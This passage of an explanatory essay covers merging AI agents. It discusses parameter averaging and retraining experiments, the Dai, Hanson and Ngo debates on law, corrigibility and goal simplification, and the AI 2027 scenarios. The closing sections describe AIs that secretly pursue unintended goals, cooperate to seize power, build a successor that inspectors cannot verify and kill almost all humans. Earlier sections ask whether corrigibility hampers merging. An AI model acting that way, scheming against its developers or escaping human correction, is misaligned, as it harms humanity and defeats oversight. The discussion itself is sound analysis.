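Lee and colleagues' test also compares the merger with each agent having full control, so it is very strict when agents really disagree. In the earlier three-answer example, Alice's model earns her a reward of 1.67 when it answers alone and 1.23 after the merger, so she loses by this test, as does Bob. But Alice usually can't have full control if the merger fails, because Bob has resources too. If they would otherwise toss a coin for control, each would get 1.17 on average, and both would gain from merging.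 The theorems are therefore more useful for describing whether the parts of one network fit together than for predicting which agents will agree to merge.

Lee and colleagues also consider agents that are themselves groups, and show that such an agent can gain from joining a larger group while one of its own parts loses. For example, if Alice's model represents a family, a merger that is good for the family may still be bad for one of its members.

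### Averaging the parameters

Multiplying probabilities requires running every original network each time the merged agent acts. Averaging the networks' parameters produces a single network of the original size but often fails, because a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its parameters.

A tiny network that multiplies its input by u × v returns the input unchanged when u = v = 1 and also when u = v = −1. Averaging these two networks gives u = v = 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. Shi and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen in the attention layers of a language model. These layers multiply two matrices, and reversing the signs of both doesn't affect the model's answers but can ruin an average with another model.

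Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid most of this trouble by starting every network from the same pre-trained model. They train one copy on each reward function and then average the copies' parameters, using whatever weights the user wants. The method depends on two hypotheses:

- For each reward function, the averaged network scores at least as well as the weighted average of the original networks' scores.
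- The averaged networks reach the Pareto frontier, at least among the networks that this kind of training can produce.

If the first hypothesis holds, Alice and Bob each do at least as well with the averaged network as they would by picking one of their two networks at random, using the averaging weights as probabilities. If the second holds too, then for any weighted sum of the rewards, some weighted average of the parameters maximises it. The weights on the parameters may differ from those on the rewards, though Rame and colleagues found in an image-captioning test that using the same weights came close to the best result.

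Neither hypothesis is guaranteed. Rame and colleagues proved that both hold approximately in a simplified model where the networks stay close together, and they warn that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch. Shi and colleagues proved that, with the usual penalty, sometimes no average of the parameters gives the best policy for a weighted sum. If the networks differ only in a linear final layer, averaging that layer's parameters is exactly equivalent to multiplying the networks' probabilities. Two AIs from different developers, with different architectures, have no matching parameters to average.

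Under the right conditions, averaging worked nearly as well as retraining. Rame and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for accuracy. They measured the area between the best possible scores and the frontier each method reached, so lower is better. For news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining on combined rewards scored 0.340. For Reddit posts, averaging did slightly better, 1.176 to 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, while retraining needed a new run for each weighting of the rewards.

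### Combining skills and reconciling goals

Averaging may also weaken what each network has learnt. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, combined three agents trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One wrote code, one used software tools and one answered questions about long documents. Training had changed only 3.2% of the coding agent's parameters, compared with 46.2% for the tool agent and 54.3% for the long-document agent. If training changed a parameter in only one agent, a plain average of the three divides that change by three.

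Yuan and colleagues therefore averaged the changes to a parameter only when at least two agents had changed it. They kept the other changes at full strength or made them slightly larger. The table shows the average score over 12 tests of coding, tool use and long documents.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 |
| Coding agent | 49.4 |
| Tool agent | 54.2 |
| Long-document agent | 57.8 |
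| Best earlier merging method | 63.3 |
| Merged, with single-agent changes at full strength | 64.8 |
| Merged, with single-agent changes enlarged | 66.6 |

The merged agent scored higher overall than any of the originals, partly because each original was tested mostly outside its speciality. But it also beat some of them at their own tasks. On one of the harder tool-use tests, it scored 70.8, compared with the tool agent's 58.3.

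These agents have different skills, but the tests don't require them to settle a disagreement. Writing good code doesn't make an agent worse at answering a question about a document, so the only trade-off is over space in the network. Suppose Yuan and colleagues' method combined one AI that had learnt to make paperclips in one factory with another that had learnt to make thumbtacks in a second. The merged AI might run both factories well, but we still wouldn't know what it would do with a tonne of ore that either factory could use, which is what the original AIs would have to agree on.

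The method also has no setting that corresponds to Alice's and Bob's weights. It keeps at full strength a change that only Alice's network made and averages the changes that both networks made, regardless of how much Alice or Bob cares about the result. A programmer could add weights, but the number of parameters that training changed doesn't show what they should be. Training changed fewer than a tenth as many parameters in the coding agent as in the tool agent, but that doesn't mean the coding agent should matter less.

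Some tests by Rame and colleagues come closer to a conflict. In one, they trained a simulated humanoid to walk, with one reward for speed alone and another that also penalised forceful movements. The averaged network did better on both rewards than choosing between the two walkers at random would have on average, although retraining with equal weights on the two rewards did slightly better.

In another test, networks had to find objects in pictures. Training a network to find small objects made it worse at finding large ones. Averaging networks trained for small, medium and large objects produced a network about as good as the original model across all sizes, so the effects of the specialised training had cancelled out. Retraining a single network on all three rewards did no better, which suggests that averaging didn't cause this.

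Many of the other rewards in these experiments conflict less than they seem to. For several language tasks, Rame and colleagues paired reward models that both scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Good results in such tests are weak evidence that merging would work for two agents with opposite goals. Shi and colleagues' combination of harmlessness and humour is a better test, and there retraining did better than multiplying the probabilities.

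### Retraining on both reward functions

The most direct way to merge the agents is to train a new network on a × r_A + b × r_B. The network tries an answer, both reward functions score it, and training makes answers with a high weighted total more likely. Unlike the other methods, this can find a compromise that neither original agent would choose. In Shi and colleagues' example, the original models never gave two of the four possible answers. The new network would eventually try both, and their scores would show which one was worth ½ to both Alice and Bob.

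Retraining requires a separate run for each choice of weights. Yuan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on several tasks at once also requires the training environments and reward models for all of them, which they consider impractical in real applications.

It also requires someone to have both reward functions, or at least a way to get scores from them. Alice and Bob could each score the new network's answers while keeping their reward functions secret. But each would then have a reason to exaggerate their scores, and neither could check the other's.

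MODPO needs less information. It trains on Bob's preferences and calculates Alice's reward from her model's probabilities, using the formula that links them to the reference model. In a test that balanced helpfulness against safety, Shi and colleagues found that MODPO did slightly better than multiplying the models' probabilities. However, it still relies on that formula, so it works only if Alice's developer used a suitable penalty and the reference model is still available. Otherwise, someone would have to infer her reward function from her AI's behaviour, which usually fits many functions.

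Even the original reward functions may not describe what the AIs want. Suppose Bob's developer rewarded a robot for filling a barn with grain, and the robot learnt to fill the barn with anything heavy. A network retrained on the reward function might deliver grain, but the robot would have no reason to give that network its resources. Multiplying probabilities would preserve some of the robot's habit of collecting heavy objects, because this method uses the robot's learnt behaviour. Retraining is therefore better suited to owners who want to combine their AIs than to AIs that decide for themselves whether to merge.

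## What follows if some agents can merge and others cannot?

Developers can average two networks trained from the same pre-trained model, but they can't do this with networks that have different architectures, or with a network and a person. If AIs learn to merge, some of them may be left out, and humans probably will be. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that AIs that merge easily would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws for protection. Dai also concluded that an AI that must let humans correct it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't have to, which would put the correctable AI at a disadvantage.

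### Would merged AIs still need laws?

Dai was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care less about what future robots want and more about whether they obey the law. Hanson compared the problem to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees need the locals to respect their property, but not to share their values. In his view, if robots far more capable than humans used the same law among themselves as with humans, people could live comfortably in a world they no longer ran. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson pointed out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people with different values.

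This protection depends on the AIs needing the law too. Suppose 20 AIs hold property under one legal system, and one of them seizes Alice's farm. The other 19 have a reason to object, because they could be next. If all 20 merge, no other AI is left to object, and the merged agent will leave the farm alone only if doing so serves its goal. Dai concluded that if AIs can merge, trying to preserve today's laws for their era would probably be futile.

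*The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture announcement, makes the related argument that people benefit from law partly because they can process only so much information, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, so agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

Humans could lose the law's protection even if the AIs never merge. One reader of Dai's post pointed out that the European colonial powers often fought each other but still divided much of Africa and Asia more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected protection from the treaties that kept the peace in Europe would have been disastrously wrong. AIs could likewise respect each other's property but not Alice's.

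The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects something similar. In his example, 20 superintelligent AIs with different utility functions cooperate with each other, and humans can't take part because they can't reason reliably about the AIs' code. In *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, Hanson called it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would merge into a single system.

### Is wanting the same thing enough?

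Hanson also objected that agents can have identical values and still coordinate badly. Suppose two AIs both want only paperclips. One has wire, the other has fuel, and each can go to either of two factories. If they can't communicate and each picks a factory at random, half the time they end up in different places and make nothing.

Dai replied that most coordination costs in the real world seem to come from differences in values. Staff in large companies shirk and fight over territory, and nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Academics often focus on publishing papers rather than on the most important problems, because an agreement that rewards publication is easier to enforce. Hanson's objection is stronger against AIs that adopt the same utility function but stay separate. A single merged agent could send the wire and the fuel to the same factory, though if it ran thousands of copies,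 it would still have to keep them informed.

Dai also gave an example of why enforcement matters. Two countries, A and B, know that A would conquer B with 90% probability in a war costing each $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll, it can still attack, so B's chance of being conquered rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%. As with the earlier coin toss, two AIs could avoid this by handing their resources to a successor before the roll.

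In a summary of Dai's post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, the writer agreed that cooperation will probably get easier but expected no sharp break with the past. The writer assumed by default that AI won't alter long-term trends, since most technologies haven't disrupted centuries-long trends in how people resolve conflicts. The writer also thought that Dai relied too heavily on explicit utility functions.

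Dai argued that designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and that competition will favour them. The newsletter's author replied that evolution also favours organisms that benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai said the argument covered only cooperation that a mechanism makes mutual.

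Past trends are a weak guide to what would happen if AIs could verify a successor's goals, because no earlier technology let two parties replace themselves with a single successor. But AIs may never be able to verify those goals, and some of their features could make cooperation harder. One reader noted that a person who breaks an agreement has a body that the authorities can find, while a program can copy itself anywhere in the world. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) attributes the difficulty to development methods that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, even though it changes in response to AIs.

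### AIs that accept correction

Dai also concluded that corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work, may be unable to merge with some other AIs. Suppose that Alice's AI is corrigible and must ensure that any successor is too, while Bob's AI accepts corrections from nobody. If the successor accepts Alice's corrections, Bob's AI has given its resources to something that she can turn against it. If the successor doesn't accept them, Alice's AI has broken its own rule. The same problem arises if Bob's AI is corrigible but accepts corrections only from Bob.

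Dai wrote that this would "seemingly" make a merger impossible, but it might only make one less attractive. Suppose Bob's AI expects 50 units of utility on its own, 60 from a merger, and nothing if Alice changes the successor to serve only her. Bob's AI should still merge if it thinks the chance of that change is below one in six, since 5/6 × 60 = 50. Alice could remove the risk by giving up her right to change the successor, but then she couldn't fix the merged utility function if it turned out to be wrong.

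If merging is a big advantage, a corrigible AI could be as intelligent as each of its rivals and still lose to them once they merged. Dai therefore argued that researchers who want safe AIs to stay competitive must also preserve those AIs' ability to coordinate with others.

### The pressure to simplify

Agents that can't merge may try to become agents that can. In the 2025 discussion with Ngo, Dai argued that if expected utility maximisers merge easily, humans and the AIs that serve them will have an incentive to become expected utility maximisers too. They might do it to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. Dai worried that they would do it before they fully understood what their utility functions should be.

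Suppose Alice and Bob compete for 100 units of resources, and neither can fully write down what they want. Either could adopt a simple written goal, which would make it easier to find partners and win resources. But the written goal would capture only 80% of what they care about, so each unit would be worth 0.8 to them instead of 1.

| Who simplifies? | Alice's resources | Worth to Alice | Bob's resources | Worth to Bob |
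|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only Alice | 70 | 56 | 30 | 30 |
| Only Bob | 30 | 30 | 70 | 56 |
| Both | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Alice does better if she simplifies, no matter what Bob does, and the same is true of Bob. So they both simplify and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each.

Ngo was more optimistic. He argued that few agents want simpler goals, so most have a strong incentive to agree not to compete in this way. Even agents with very simple goals might keep spending some resources on the values of their less powerful predecessors, because this would give each generation less reason to fight the next. Ngo calls this the generational contract. He also pointed out that the universe is very big, which leaves a lot of room for deals that benefit everyone.

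An agreement not to simplify would help Alice and Bob, but each could gain 6 units by secretly breaking it. They would have to enforce it while each one's goals were still too complicated for the other to check.

One reader objected that the size of the universe may not help much either if agents value the last galaxy as much as the first. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) estimates that trading can at most double what two such agents with different goals get, and only if they find something that serves both goals almost perfectly.

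The gains can be much larger if agents share some of their values. In Forethought's example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values simulations of themselves 1,000 times as much as a good they all value a little, such as a flourishing civilisation. If they all spend their galaxies on the shared good, each gets the benefit of a million galaxies' worth of it, and is 1,000 times better off by their own standards than if everyone had spent their galaxies on simulations. But each person would rather let the others contribute. Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to escape even with superintelligent AI, partly because people could modify themselves to stop valuing the shared good to avoid contributing. That would be another way to gain by simplifying one's goals.

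The reader who objected to the argument from the size of the universe still agreed with Ngo that humans may not need to simplify their goals. A coalition could keep humans alive and return their resources later. That instruction is short, and it leaves people free to work out what they want.

### Companies, royal families and dictators

Ngo at first doubted that AIs with explicit utility functions would be competitive enough to matter, just as purely symbolic AI can't compete with deep learning. He took the worry more seriously after thinking about how humans merge:

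- Companies come close to having an explicit goal, which is to maximise shareholder value. This helps them to raise money and to buy each other.
- Royal marriages joined countries together, as in the unification of Spain. Each country's messy interests gave way to the simpler interests of its royal family.
- If a small council ends up deciding the future of advanced AI, a dictator could bring a country into the coalition in return for a seat. Citizens of a democracy might be torn over giving their current leader so much power.

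Ngo concluded that merging depends more on having legible goals (goals that others can understand) than on maximising expected utility. An opaque policy might maximise expected utility and still be hard to merge. Ngo suggested that an agent that wants money but avoids risk has legible goals without maximising expected utility. A reader pointed out that such an agent can maximise expected utility, for example if its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. The AI that puts fire safety before paperclips is a better example, because its goals fit in one sentence but no utility function represents them.

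The human cases support Ngo's point about legibility, but they also illustrate Dai's worry. In each case, a few people with simple interests make a deal on behalf of many people with complicated ones. Shareholder value leaves out much of what the staff want, and a dictator's seat on the council may not benefit the country.

Corporate mergers and royal marriages are imperfect models of a merger between AIs. Two companies can agree on a price and still face the agency costs that Dai began with. A royal couple can't specify what their heir will want. Dai noted in 2019 that people usually hand their resources to their children as late as possible, whereas merging AIs would hand theirs to their successor as soon as possible.

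People can partly merge even though their goals are illegible. Most people give some weight to the welfare of their friends and family without writing down a formula. The members of the European Union pool some of their powers by agreeing on procedures, which is closer to Ngo's coalitional agents than to a weighted sum of utility functions.

### A treaty AI

*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a merger in detail. In one of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both superintelligent and secretly pursue goals that their developers never intended. By 2029 the two countries are heavily armed, and the AIs propose a peace deal in which they would design a successor together, Consensus-1, that wants both countries to flourish. Under international monitoring, each country then replaces the chips that run its old AI with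 chips that run the new one.

| Step | Does it assume readable goals? |
|---|---|
| The AIs agree on a compromise | Partly: each has to judge whether a proposed successor would serve it |
| They build the compromise into Consensus-1 | Yes: they have to give the new AI a chosen goal and confirm that it has it |
| Each country replaces its chips | No: inspectors only have to check what is running |
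| Consensus-1 looks for hidden data centres | Indirectly: it will do this only if it has the intended goal |

According to *AI 2027*, building in the compromise is impossible today but should be easy once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. Replacing the chips is harder to do safely, though the process itself gives some protection against cheating. A country that cheats when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the new AI running on 30% of its own infrastructure, as well as everything the other side has.

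The inspectors in the story can examine the chips but can't see that Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In 2030, it kills almost all humans. The American AI's goals trace back to an earlier model whose drives *AI 2027* describes as complicated and messy. So in this forecast, AIs can merge without simplifying their goals, provided they understand them well enough to build them into a successor.

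The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) is a later scenario with two kinds of merger. First, two misaligned AIs join forces inside a Chinese company, where hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together. Neither can seize power alone, so they cooperate without needing to read each other's goals. Later they make a deal with Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. The three divide space 50–25–25 and design another Consensus-1 to enforce the division. Elara-3 accepts one of the smaller shares partly because it is risk-averse, and risk aversion also weakens an agent's position under the Nash solution.

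Elara-3 defers to humans, so by Dai's argument it should struggle to merge with AIs that don't. It avoids the problem by reporting the talks to the White House, which approves the deal, and continuing to exist alongside the enforcer. Even so, humans lose three quarters of space, and most world leaders don't know what the treaty contains. The AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

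The scenario's author tried other endings without this kind of Consensus-1 and ran into problems, but wasn't sure whether the problems reflected how the world works or a lack of imagination. The idea came from *AI 2027*, so its reappearance is not independent evidence that AIs will merge in this way.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal from the same group that doesn't depend on reading an AI's goals. The United States and China would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could check the other's activity. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. The two countries would then have to keep inspecting each other for as long as the deal lasted, which Dai hoped a merger would make unnecessary.
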